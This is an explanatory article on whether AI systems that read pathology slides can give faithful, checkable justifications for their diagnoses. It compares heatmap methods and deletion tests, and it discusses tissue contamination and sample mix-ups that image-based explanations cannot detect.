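# Whether AI systems can give faithful, checkable justifications for diagnoses from pathology slides

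## What a pathologist has to justify

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue, cells and body fluids. Most cancer diagnoses depend on histopathology, the part of pathology in which a specially trained doctor examines thin slices of solid tissue under a microscope or on a screen. AI systems now analyze the same slides. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 studies, names two products that regulators have approved for detecting cancer, Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen.

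A surgeon about to operate can ask the pathologist why the slide shows cancer and how the laboratory knows the tissue came from the patient. An AI system may be able to answer only one of these questions.

### From biopsy to signed report

Suppose a mammogram shows a suspicious area in a woman's breast. A radiologist takes a few thin cores of tissue with a needle and puts them in formalin, a formaldehyde solution that stops decay by linking the tissue's proteins together. This step is called fixation. At Bicêtre Hospital, near Paris, it takes at least six hours for biopsies and 24 to 48 hours for surgical specimens, according to *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology*, which tested an AI tool on the hospital's cases.

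Tissue has to stay linked to the patient it came from. *Prior to Implementation of Digital Pathology* describes a department where specimens arrive in barcoded containers. A pathologist or technician examines the specimen by eye, writes a description, cuts out the relevant parts and places them in small cassettes that carry the identifying barcode.

Alcohol and xylene then remove the water from the tissue, and paraffin wax replaces it. A technician embeds the tissue in a block of wax, cuts sections 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick, floats them on a water bath and mounts them on glass. Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, a guide to pathology for computer scientists, point out that embedding fixes the plane of the image, so a structure at a bad angle in the block may not appear at all. The sections are almost transparent until someone stains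 them, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns the rest of the cell and the surrounding proteins pink. A coverslip goes on top. Any of these steps can spoil a slide, and some can put the wrong tissue on it.

A scanner then photographs the glass slide at high magnification to produce a whole-slide image, which for a large sample can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side and 10 gigabytes. The file also holds lower-resolution copies so that a viewer can zoom in and out, as on an online map.

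Pathologists first read the clinical history and check that the slide matches the written description of the specimen and the material in the wax block. The history alone can decide between two diseases that look the same on a slide. Dammak and colleagues give the example of ulcerative colitis and a colitis that accompanies diverticula (pouches in the bowel wall). Pathologists then examine the tissue at 2× or 4× magnification for its overall layout and at 20× or 40× for nuclei, dividing cells and other fine detail. They may then use further stains.

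In the woman's biopsy, say, low magnification shows a few ducts crowded with cells, and high magnification shows that the cells all look alike. That uniformity makes usual ductal hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth, less likely. The remaining possibilities are atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that is not yet cancer, and low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, a carcinoma still confined to the ducts. These two have the same cells and architecture but differ in extent, with the line at about 2 millimetres or two duct spaces, as Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*. Whether a woman has surgery increasingly depends on which of these diagnoses she receives, and pathologists find it hard to choose between them. In an earlier study that Hernandez and colleagues cite, pathologists agreed with the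 reference diagnosis in about half of the atypical cases, compared with more than nine in ten invasive cancers.

The signed report states the conclusion, often in hedged terms such as "suggestive of" or "consistent with". It may also list alternative diagnoses and recommend more tests.

### Three questions about one slide

If a pathologist reports atypical ductal hyperplasia, the surgeon can ask what in the tissue supports that diagnosis. The pathologist can point to uniform cells in a particular duct and a lesion 1.5 millimetres across. A second pathologist can open the same image and measure the same duct.

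The surgeon could also ask what produced the conclusion. Nobody can settle this for a pathologist, and normally nobody tries. Experts often recognise a pattern before they can say which features they recognised it by, and their stated reasons can be checked against the tissue however they reached the diagnosis. The question matters more for an AI model. Its output comes from a computation with up to billions of parameters, and if nobody knows which parts of the image that output depends on, a model that did well on past slides may not do well at a hospital with a different scanner or stain.

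The remaining question, which neither answer addresses, is whether the slide represents the patient. A fragment of someone else's carcinoma can land on the glass (pathologists call such a contaminant a floater). A model that scores the slide as malignant because of this fragment has responded to real cancer cells, and a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the regions that a method scores as important to the result, would mark the right spot. The diagnosis would still be wrong, because the cells did not come from this woman.

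The evidence against such an error is mostly outside the image, in barcodes, the specimen description and the wax block, from which the laboratory can cut a fresh section. Dammak and colleagues note that a pathologist can usually have a doubtful slide remade, but an algorithm typically cannot request a better sample. Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* that the weight a model gives to a region does not measure image quality, and that tissue-encoding networks process whatever regions they receive.

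### Systems that return a label and systems that return text

Two kinds of AI system matter most for these questions. A slide classifier takes a whole-slide image and returns a label or a score without reasons. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Many systems of both kinds depend on a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of unlabelled tissue images.

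A whole-slide image is too large for a network to process in one piece, so software cuts it into small squares called tiles, and the foundation model turns each tile into a list of numbers. GigaPath-Flash, which Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues (2026) describe in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash*, turns a tile of 224 by 224 pixels into 384 numbers. The largest slide in one of their test sets had 31,469 tiles, which makes about 12 million numbers. Similar-looking tissue tends to get similar numbers, but none of the 384 numbers is labelled as a feature such as "nuclear size". Foundation models train on more tiles than people could label by hand. *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026* (2026), a paper on classifying brain tumours, reports that UNI, a widely used model of this type, learned from more than 100 million tiles.

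The classifier that Hernandez and colleagues studied is typical of what comes next. They took four foundation models, left them unchanged, and trained a small network on top, using 547 breast slides from a public collection called BRACS. The small network gives every tile a weight and averages the tiles by those weights:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here hᵢ is the set of numbers describing tile i, and the weights aᵢ are positive and add up to one. The last step converts z into a probability for each of seven diagnoses. Their version computes a separate set of weights for each diagnosis. This method is called attention-based multiple-instance learning, and "attention" refers only to the weights.

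During training, the network receives one label per slide, with no indication of which tiles contain the lesion. In BRACS, that label is the most severe lesion the experts marked, so only 39% of the slides with marked atypical ductal hyperplasia have that diagnosis as their label. A slide correctly labelled as carcinoma in situ may also contain a good deal of atypical tissue that the label does not record.

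Some foundation models add a second network that combines the tiles of a whole slide before classification. GigaPath-Flash and TITAN both do this. TITAN was trained on 336,000 slides and 183,000 reports, according to *MOSAIC* (2026). The second network tends to improve accuracy, but it also mixes information between tiles. Innani and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to gain even the modest insight that tile weights provide.

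Vision-language models must link tissue to words. CONCH, a foundation model for images and text, learned to do this from about 1.17 million captioned images, by giving each image numbers close to those of its caption. In systems that generate text, another component passes the image's numbers to a language model, which writes the answer. PathChat and SlideChat answer questions about pathology images in this way, and HistoGPT drafts reports. Their output looks much more like a pathologist's reasons than a bare label does. But Innani and colleagues caution that such models mainly describe what is in an image, which is different from identifying the features that drive a particular prediction.

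### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes why the model gave its output, while a justification gives the reasons for believing that the diagnosis is true of the patient, including the reasons for ruling out an error. Miller (2017) makes nearly the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. For him, a justification gives the reasons a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. A pathologist who measures the duct and checks the block has justified the diagnosis, even if it began as a hunch.

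An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if an expert finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show that an explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A program trained on explanations written by people can write one for each decision another program makes. These explanations will read well, but nothing guarantees that they describe the program that made the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a model's prediction of reoffending, and conclude that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it. An explanation can also give sound arguments for an answer and still be unfaithful, since the model may have reached that answer in another way. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023)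 quotes a definition by Camburu that makes this distinction.

The breast slides include an example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. On slides where experts have outlined atypical ductal hyperplasia, the attention weights rank the tiles inside the outline above most of the others, so a heatmap of the weights would suggest that the model based its result on the lesion. Hernandez and colleagues tested this interpretation by deleting the lesion's tiles and, for comparison, the same number of tiles at random. Deleting the lesion lowered the model's score for the correct category on slides of carcinoma in situ, but not on slides of atypical hyperplasia. The weights also ranked the lesion equally well whether or not the model had classified the slide correctly.

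Two details weaken the example somewhat. On 60 to 73% of the atypical slides, none of the 16 most heavily weighted tiles lay inside the lesion, which an attentive reader might notice. The experts also outlined only representative lesions, so some atypical tissue may have remained after the deletion.

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that shows the opposite case. The researchers used tiles of 200 by 200 pixels and replaced a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of every cancer tile with one colour, close enough to the stain that it was hardly visible on some tiles. A classifier trained on these tiles reached 100% accuracy on the test set, and its heatmaps marked the square rather than the tissue. The heatmaps are very probably faithful, since the researchers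 had planted the cue and knew that it gave away the answer, but they give no reason to believe that a patient has cancer.

Both examples relied on a test that could have come out the other way. Such a test makes an account checkable, because someone other than its author can examine the account and find it wrong. Testing a justification may involve measuring a duct or cutting a new section. Explanations are harder to test because nobody can directly observe a model's decision process. Researchers use stand-ins like the deletion test, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that each stand-in relies on its own assumptions.

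Innani and colleagues set a fairly high standard for explanations in pathology. They treat showing where a model focused as visualization. For verification, they require evidence that covering the highlighted region changes the prediction, that the model responds to features clinicians define, and that the explanation stays consistent across hospitals, scanners and stains. Only a few studies in the field examine all three together.

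### Seven terms for pathology

Authors in this field often use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Innani and colleagues propose fixed meanings for these and four other terms.

| Term | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can a pathologist follow the model from its structure or normal output, with nothing added? | A formula that grades a tumour from nuclear area, number of dividing cells and gland density |
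| Explainability | Does faithful and suitable evidence accompany the output? | A heatmap, or a score for a named tissue pattern, beside a prostate cancer grade |
| Transparency | Do outsiders have enough information to scrutinise, reproduce and monitor the system? | Published preprocessing steps, results by patient group and known failures |
| Causal validity | Does the highlighted feature influence the prediction? | Covering the highlighted tumour weakens the prediction |
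| Causability | Does the explanation help a pathologist form a useful, clinically meaningful understanding? | The heatmap marks glands of a recognised high-grade shape, and not the edge of the slide |
| Justifiability | Can a hospital reasonably defend using the system? | Evidence of accuracy, calibration and fairness for a grading tool |
| Contestability | Can pathologists and patients inspect, challenge and override the output? | A pathologist overrides a grade, records the disagreement and triggers a review |

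The most important distinction is between causal validity and causability. Causal validity concerns the model alone, so an experimenter can test it by changing the image and running the model again. Testing causability requires pathologists, because it concerns the person reading the explanation. The planted square has causal validity but not causability. The heatmap over the atypical lesion is nearly the reverse. It highlights tissue that a pathologist would recognise as relevant, but removing that tissue did not change the score. Innani and colleagues hold that clinical trust requires both properties.

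Causability depends on agreement with established criteria, so a model that had found a real sign of disease unknown to pathologists would do badly on it. Causal validity shows only that a feature drives the model's prediction, and that feature may have no part in the disease.

"Justifiability" is also narrower than it sounds, because it applies only to a hospital's decision to use a system. A tool with an excellent validation record can meet it without giving any reasons for the diagnosis of the woman with the breast biopsy. None of the seven terms covers whether the tissue on the slide is hers. The tests of an explanation all start from the image, so an explanation could pass them even if the diagnosis was based on a contaminant.

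## Heatmaps and whether the highlighted tissue drives the result

Most published heatmaps of slide classifiers show attention weights, which the model has already calculated, so drawing the map takes little extra computation. On the breast slides, the weights highlighted the atypical lesion even though deleting it did not lower the model's score. This is possible because of how the method uses the weights to calculate the score.

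### Weights and evidence

In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) proposed the method as a general way to classify a collection of items that has only one label, and tried it on breast and colon cancer images. A small network gives each tile a raw score sᵢ = u·tanh(Vhᵢ). The tile's weight is then aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)), and the weighted average is z = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ. In the simplest version, with two possible diagnoses, the output is w·z + b. The model predicts cancer if the output is above 0, and 1/(1 + e^(−output)) gives the predicted probability of cancer. Training sets the numbers in u, V, w and b.

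Since z = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, the output w·z + b equals a₁(w·h₁) + … + aₙ(w·hₙ) + b. An attention heatmap shows each tile's weight aᵢ but not its tile score w·hᵢ, which is the evidence the tile holds for or against cancer.

Take a slide with three tiles and b = −1.

| Tile | Weight | Tile score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |

The output is 0 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.3, which gives a probability of 0.43, so the model classifies the slide as benign. Removing tile 1, the brightest on the heatmap, rescales the remaining weights to 0.67 and 0.33, which raises the output to 1.33 and the probability to 0.79. Tile 1 held no evidence, but including it reversed the classification because it took weight that would otherwise have gone mostly to tile 2.

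Training does not ensure that the tiles with high attention weights are the ones that drive the result. The network is trained on one label per slide, and any combination of weights and tile scores that produces the right label satisfies that training. Ilse and colleagues wrote that high weights should "ideally" fall on the tiles that make a slide positive, and they described the weights as a proxy for tile-level scores. Many later papers have assumed that high weights do fall on those tiles.

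Colour scales make heatmaps more misleading. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020), which introduced a widely used classifier called CLAM, converts the weights to percentile ranks before colouring them. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales the scores on each slide to run from 0 to 1. With either scale, some tissue is bright on every slide, including slides with no tumour. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports that attention maps of tumour-free lymph node slides always had strong false-positive regions. Clinicians viewed heatmaps of brain tumours for *TPMIL* (2023), and some of the bright areas turned out to be artefacts. Because the weights are never negative, the colours also cannot distinguish tissue that supports the diagnosis from tissue that contradicts it.

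### Tracing the output back to the tissue

Other heatmaps start from the output and work backwards. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures, for each input number, how much the output score would change if that number rose slightly. Grad-CAM applies the same idea to the grids of features that an image network computes partway through. It multiplies each grid by the gradient of the output with respect to that grid and adds up the results, so the heatmap can be no finer than the grids.

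Slopes mislead when the output has levelled off. If a slide holds so much tumour that the probability is already 0.999, a slight change to any tile does almost nothing, and the slopes are close to zero on the very tissue that decided the case. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a neutral input, the baseline x′, and moving in small steps to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope of the output F with respect to input i along the way)

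The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so every score is relative to the baseline, and a neutral slide is hard to define. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) note that a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning in the model, while the average of all tiles is biased towards the most common class. For a tumour slide, they instead use tiles from tumour-free slides. That seems sensible, but the map then shows how the slide differs from normal tissue, and someone has to choose that comparison first.

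Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the model's output among the tiles. Starting at the last layer, it gives each unit in the previous layer a share proportional to that unit's contribution, and repeats this until the shares reach the tiles. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) adapted LRP to slides in *xMIL*. Their version, xMIL-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants at the averaging step. In the three-tile example, this gives scores of 0, 0.8 and −0.1 (the last column of the table), so tile 1 is not highlighted, tile 2 counts for cancer and tile 3 counts against it. The scores add up to the output minus the part that comes from b.

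Signed scores can explain a mistake. Hense and colleagues' model missed a human papillomavirus (HPV) infection in a head and neck tumour. The xMIL-LRP map showed evidence for infection along the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found a high density of lymphocytes at the border, which is a known but inconsistent sign of HPV. The attention map of the same slide did not distinguish the two areas.

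But treating the weights as constants keeps an LRP map of the three-tile slide from showing that tile 1 reversed the call, since tile 1 acted only through the other tiles' weights.

### Removing tissue and running the model again

Early tests of heatmaps altered the network rather than the tissue. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers and drew the heatmaps again. A heatmap that explains a trained network should change when the training is removed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but some popular methods produced nearly the same heatmap because they mostly traced edges in the image. These "sanity checks" can expose a bad method, but passing them is only weak evidence that a method is faithful, since a heatmap may change with the network and still misrepresent it.

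In 2019, Hägele and colleagues used cells marked by experts to measure how well heatmaps separated cancer cells from other cells. They assumed that an ideal tumour detector would take every cancer cell into account, but a real one may not. A low score could therefore mean that the heatmap is poor or that the model bases its decision on a few cells.

To test whether a region affects the output, an experimenter has to change the region and measure the result. In occlusion, the experimenter covers one region at a time and records how the output changes. For a deletion curve, the experimenter covers the region that the heatmap ranks highest, then the next as well, and so on, plotting the model's confidence at each step. If the ranking is faithful, confidence falls fast and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked regions first,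 so a faithful ranking produces a large area. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, uses both curves.

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, use a version for slides that they call patch flipping. They sort the tiles by heatmap score, divide them into 100 groups and remove the groups one after another, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. The faithfulness score is the average output when the lowest-ranked tiles go first minus the average when the highest-ranked go first. For the three-tile slide, removing single tiles gives these outputs:

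| Ranking and order of removal | All tiles | One removed | Two removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × score, lowest first | −0.3 | −0.11 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| Weight × score, highest first | −0.3 | −1.13 | −2.00 | −1.14 |
| Attention, lowest first | −0.3 | −0.11 | −1.00 | −0.47 |
| Attention, highest first | −0.3 | 1.33 | −2.00 | −0.32 |

Ranking by weight × score earns 0.86 − (−1.14) = 2.0. Ranking by attention earns −0.15, which is slightly worse than useless.

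Removing one region at a time can also miss evidence. Suppose a slide consists of two identical tumour tiles, each with a weight of 0.5 and a tile score of 4, and b is again −1, so the output is 3. If either tile is removed, the other's weight rises to 1 and the output is still 3, so neither tile would appear to matter. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, name this as a weakness of their own search method. The weakness is serious in pathology because a large tumour may fill thousands of similar tiles.

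### Why blanking out tissue can mislead

Innani and colleagues warn that covering tissue with a plain colour creates an artefact unlike any tissue, which distorts the resulting heatmap. The foundation model still turns a grey square into numbers, and the small network still gives it a weight. Suppose someone greys out tile 1 in the example, and the grey square receives the same weight of 0.7 but a tile score of −1. The output falls from −0.3 to −1.0, whereas removing the tile raised it to 1.33. An experimenter who greyed out the tile would wrongly conclude that it supported cancer, while one who removed it would conclude that it opposed cancer.

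Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. Danese and colleagues replace a region with a coarse mosaic of its own average colours. Vu and colleagues begin their insertion curves with tiles from a slide of the opposite class, then swap in tiles from the slide under study. In a third method, retraining after removal, researchers delete the top-ranked regions from every training image, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy falls. Blanked images are then no longer unfamiliar to the model, because it was trained on them. But if the disease leaves signs elsewhere in the tissue, the new model can learn those and keep its accuracy, even if the original depended entirely on the deleted regions. Innani and colleagues list this method, under the name ROAR, among the accepted tests of whether a feature drives a prediction, but it gives at best indirect evidence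 about a finished product because it tests a different model.

Attention-based models make it easier to test the effect of removing tissue. They accept any number of tiles in any order, so an experimenter can remove a tile without replacing it. The remaining tiles can still form an unfamiliar input, although Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that this problem does not arise. The model will process a lymph node that consists only of tumour, or one that has lost 95% of its tissue, but its training data may have included no such slide. Deletion curves include these extremes because they are made by removing tiles until the slide is empty.

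### Adding and removing tiles with HIPPO

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed use of tile removal. Its toolkit, HIPPO, removes tiles from a slide or adds tiles from another, then reruns the model. Users can choose the tiles from an expert's outline or the attention weights, or run a search that repeatedly tests which removals change the output most.

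They built detectors of breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes on top of six foundation models, using CAMELYON16, a public collection in which experts outlined the tumour. The detector based on UNI had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on positive and negative slides), at 1.00 on 129 test slides. Then they removed every tile that touched tumour from the 49 positive slides. The UNI detector still classified 27% of these slides as positive, including 41% of those that had held large metastases.

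Removing a further margin of about a millimetre around the tumour brought the 27% down to 12%. For 7 of the 49 slides, adding a ring of tissue that began a quarter of a millimetre outside the outline was enough to make the detector call normal lymph nodes positive on average. The detector may have picked up real changes that a metastasis causes in its surroundings, or it may have learned the tumour's boundary badly. In either case, a heatmap that highlighted the tumour would have explained its decisions only in part.

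In the opposite experiment, which tested small tumours, the researchers put one tumour tile, 0.128 millimetres wide, into each of 80 normal slides. The UNI detector missed it in 33 slides. Three of the other detectors, including the one with the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test, found it every time. All of these trials used the same tile, so a different tile could change the models' ranking. More worryingly, the search found tumour regions of up to 1.5 square millimetres that someone could add to a slide without triggering a positive call.

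In one case, a detector based on another foundation model, CTransPath, missed a metastasis, and its attention was concentrated on fat. The attention map alone could not show whether the fat caused the error, but removing the fat with HIPPO corrected the call. Adding the same fat to other positive slides made the six-model study's detectors miss a few more, with the weakest of the five tested missing 5 of 30 and each of the others missing one or two of more than 40. Tissue from elsewhere can therefore change a diagnosis even when it looks harmless, which also matters for contaminants.

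Attention failed most clearly in a test with a planted cue. The researchers put a blue square, like a mark from a pathologist's pen, into every tumour-free slide and trained a new detector. It reached perfect accuracy, and on positive slides its attention marked the metastases, but removing them did not change its predictions. The detector had learned to classify slides without blue as positive, and no heatmap can highlight something that is missing from the slide. In the experiment by Hägele and colleagues, the planted square was inside the cancer tiles, where a heatmap could highlight it. HIPPO's search did not identify the cause here either, but it showed that no single tile had more than a tiny effect, which was a useful warning.

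For predictions of survival, the most heavily weighted 1% of tiles often lowered the predicted risk in slides that the model rated high-risk. This happened in 30 of 67 such melanoma slides and 102 of 256 such breast cancer slides.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues compared HIPPO directly with attention on gliomas, a group of brain tumours. Some gliomas carry a mutation in the IDH gene, which affects the patient's outlook. They took 38 slides with the mutation that their models had misclassified as unmutated, and removed a fifth of the tiles from each. Removing the tiles chosen by HIPPO's search corrected 76% of the errors, compared with 16% for those chosen by attention. On one slide, the two selections overlapped by 89% and a reader would have had trouble telling the maps apart, but removing HIPPO's tiles raised the predicted probability of a mutation from 0.24 to 0.93, while removing attention's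 raised it only to 0.30.

The comparison behind these figures favors HIPPO, because its search selects tiles by the same measure used to judge them, which is how far their removal raises the score. Attention weights don't show whether a tile raises or lowers the score, so they were unlikely to do as well. The search was also run on slides already known to be errors. On a slide that truly lacks the mutation, the same search would look for tiles whose removal produces a false positive. HIPPO can therefore show which tissue held a score down, but a pathologist without the genetic result could not use it to correct the diagnosis. The method also works only on whole tiles and only for models that ignore tile positions, and Kaczmarzyk and colleagues acknowledge that some of its altered slides may be biologically implausible.

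### How the methods compare

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran the largest comparison of slide heatmaps. They used patch flipping to score six heatmap methods and a random ranking across 60 combinations of ten datasets, two foundation models and three kinds of slide classifier. The tasks ranged from finding metastases to predicting gene activity and survival.

Three methods clearly outperformed the others. The simplest of the three, called Single, had the best average rank, 1.8 out of 7. It gives the model one tile as if it were the whole slide and uses the output as that tile's score. LRP averaged 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention and two simple gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention was often no more faithful than chance, although it did somewhat better on classification than on the other tasks. Single's first place is more convincing because the group had itself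 developed LRP for slides.

The best method depended mainly on the classifier. Single did best for attention-based averaging. In the three-tile example, the tiles alone give outputs of −1, 3 and −2, which ranks them by their evidence. Single fails when the output depends on combinations of tiles. On the HPV slide that the model misclassified, Hense and colleagues found that each tile scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on its own, while the whole slide scored close to 0. That model was a transformer, a network that uses the other tiles to update its representation of each tile before computing the final score. LRP was consistently the most faithful method for transformers.

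Rankings of heatmap methods can also change between studies. In the 2024 study by Hense and colleagues, integrated gradients did no better than chance on most tasks with a transformer. On a lung cancer mutation task, it scored 0.99 (lower is better), compared with 0.94 for a random order, 0.64 for attention and 0.24 for LRP. Two years later, much the same group ranked it in the top three overall. The two studies used different foundation models and scoring rules. A hospital cannot treat a method's rank in one study as evidence about its own model.

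The 2026 study also compared heatmaps with spatial transcriptomics, which measures how active each gene is at known points on the tissue, independently of the model and of expert opinion. The researchers trained a model to predict a gene's total activity in a block of tissue, then checked whether its heatmap matched the activity point by point. For the gene FASN, the three leading methods reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 on three of four slides. For ERBB2, the gene behind HER2-positive breast cancer, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention did worse for both genes. Four slides is a very small sample, but a match of this kind is unlikely to occur by chance.

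A whole-slide image has too many regions to cover one at a time, so Danese and colleagues' method, WaFR, replaces large squares first and subdivides only those that change the score, down to single tiles. On CAMELYON16 it needed a median of 176 model runs per slide. It ranked tumour tiles above their neighbours with an accuracy of 0.949, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grad-CAM did better both at finding the tumour and on the deletion test, but it needs access to the inside of the model. WaFR needs only the ability to submit altered images, so a hospital could in principle use it on a vendor's closed product.

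The same study gives an example of how a heatmap can find the tumour without being faithful. On enlarged images of single metastases, a method called Sobol separated tumour from nearby tissue better than any other method that works by altering the image. But its deletion score, which measures faithfulness, was 0.896, almost the same as the 0.899 for a random map.

Some researchers want to repair attention maps rather than replace them. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) trains a second set of attention weights alongside the usual ones. The second set has to stay close to the first yet lead to a different diagnosis, so together they show which tissue supports the diagnosis and which would challenge it. On a collection of breast cancer slides, removing the most heavily weighted tiles reduced this model's performance more than an ordinary model's. The researchers also tested it on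 artificial "slides" made of handwritten digits, where the role of every digit is known. In one task, the new weights and ordinary attention found the supporting digits equally well (both scored 86.8 out of 100), but the new weights were better at finding digits that counted against the label. In a harder task, where a digit counted only next to certain others, the new weights were also better at finding supporting digits, scoring 85.7 against 76.9 for ordinary attention.

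### When two heatmaps disagree

On the three-tile slide, an attention map is brightest on tile 1 and an LRP map is brightest on tile 2. When tiles are deleted one at a time, deleting tile 1 changes the output most, moving it toward cancer. All three results are correct because they measure different things. Attention measures a tile's share of the average, LRP measures how much evidence the tile added with the weights as they were, and deletion shows what the output would have been without the tile. A pathologist who wants to know which tissue supports a cancer call needs a signed map such as LRP's. Someone who suspects that irrelevant tissue has distorted the result should delete that tissue and check how the output changes.

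When two heatmaps are meant to answer the same question but differ, the disagreement can be settled only by testing both on the model and slide in question. The test removes the top-ranked tiles of each map, and equally many random tiles for comparison, to see which removal changes the model's output most. Visual inspection can't replace this test, as the two selections with 89% overlap showed. Choosing the map that fits the tumour more neatly is worse, because it favours methods that match what the pathologist already believes. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues give this confirmation bias as a main reason to test heatmaps.

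Sometimes neither map will beat the random tiles. The evidence may be spread thinly over the slide, or it may depend on a combination of features, such as immune cells beside a certain kind of tumour. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Symb-xMIL*, observe that heatmaps show influential regions but not how the model combines evidence from them. When neither map beats the random tiles, it is more honest to show no heatmap. Agreement between maps also deserves some suspicion. LRP multiplies each tile's evidence by its attention weight, so an LRP map and an attention map can both be bright on a tile for the same reason, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation.

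## Ruling out contamination, processing errors and sample mix-ups

A heatmap can pass every deletion test even when the cancer it highlights came from another patient. *Genetic identification of endoscopic biopsies after unnecessary gastrectomy* describes such an error in a case that didn't involve AI. Surgeons removed a man's stomach after his biopsy appeared to show cancer. No one suspected a mistake until pathologists examined the whole stomach. Genetic testing showed that the biopsy contained tissue from a woman with intestinal cancer.

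The cancer cells on the slide were real, but they were not evidence about the man. Philosophers, following John Pollock, call the kind of fact that shows this an undercutting defeater. It removes the support that evidence gives to a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as an examination of the whole stomach that finds no tumour.

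The difference matters for treatment. If the laboratory had discovered the foreign tissue before the operation, it would have had to withdraw the diagnosis and ask for another biopsy, because it would not have known whether the man was free of cancer. The discovery would not have changed a slide classifier's score, which depends only on the image.

### What can go wrong with a slide

Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, describe how the wrong tissue can end up on a slide. When staff cut up specimens, a poorly cleaned tool can push tissue from one specimen into the next. Fragments can also drift between cassettes while many patients' samples share a processing tank. Floaters in the strict sense are fragments picked up later, from a water bath that staff did not clean between blocks.

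Other errors damage or hide the right tissue. Dammak and colleagues match typical artefacts to the steps that cause them. These artefacts include heat damage from surgery, poor fixation, ink, folds, uneven stain and air bubbles. The scanner can then blur the tissue or miss part of it, and software can attach the image to the wrong case or fail to deliver it. Some vision-language models will describe an image even when they haven't received one.

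| Fault | Usual origin | Visible in the image? | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped or wrong label | Clinic, cutting-up bench, slide cutting | Not if the two tissues look alike | Tracking records, specimen description, DNA |
| Foreign tissue in the wax block | Tools, transport, shared processing tank | Yes, but it may pass for the patient's own | Clinical history, specimen description, DNA |
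| Floater on the glass | Water bath, staining machine | Yes, but it may pass for the patient's own | Fresh section from the block, DNA |
| Fold, bubble, pen mark, poor stain | Cutting, coverslipping, marking, staining | Yes | Cleaning, remounting or recutting |
| Blur | Uneven tissue, scanner focus | Yes | New scan |
| Tissue missed by the scanner | Very small or pale fragments | No | Comparison with the glass slide |
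| Wrong or missing file | Software, case records | Not reliably | Match between the file and the slide's barcode |

### How often it happens

Published contamination rates vary widely, partly because researchers have counted different things. Surveys cited by Irmakci and colleagues found contaminants on up to 3% of slides, with an average area of 1 square millimetre. About one contaminant in eight looked like a tumour, and reviewers judged that 0.4% of contaminants carried a high risk of misdiagnosis. The group's institution makes a million slides a year, so it could expect 30,000 contaminated slides, 120 of them with a high risk of misdiagnosis. According to Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, ‘mistakes can happen’*, a pathologist who examines 80 to 100 slides a day can expect contaminants on two or three.

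*Contamination of histology biopsy specimen* (Burke, McCaffrey and Mackle, 2009) gives contamination rates of 0 to 8.8% from earlier reports. *Tissue Provenance*, from the College of American Pathologists (CAP), cites studies that found foreign tissue or genetic material in the wax blocks of up to one in ten cases.

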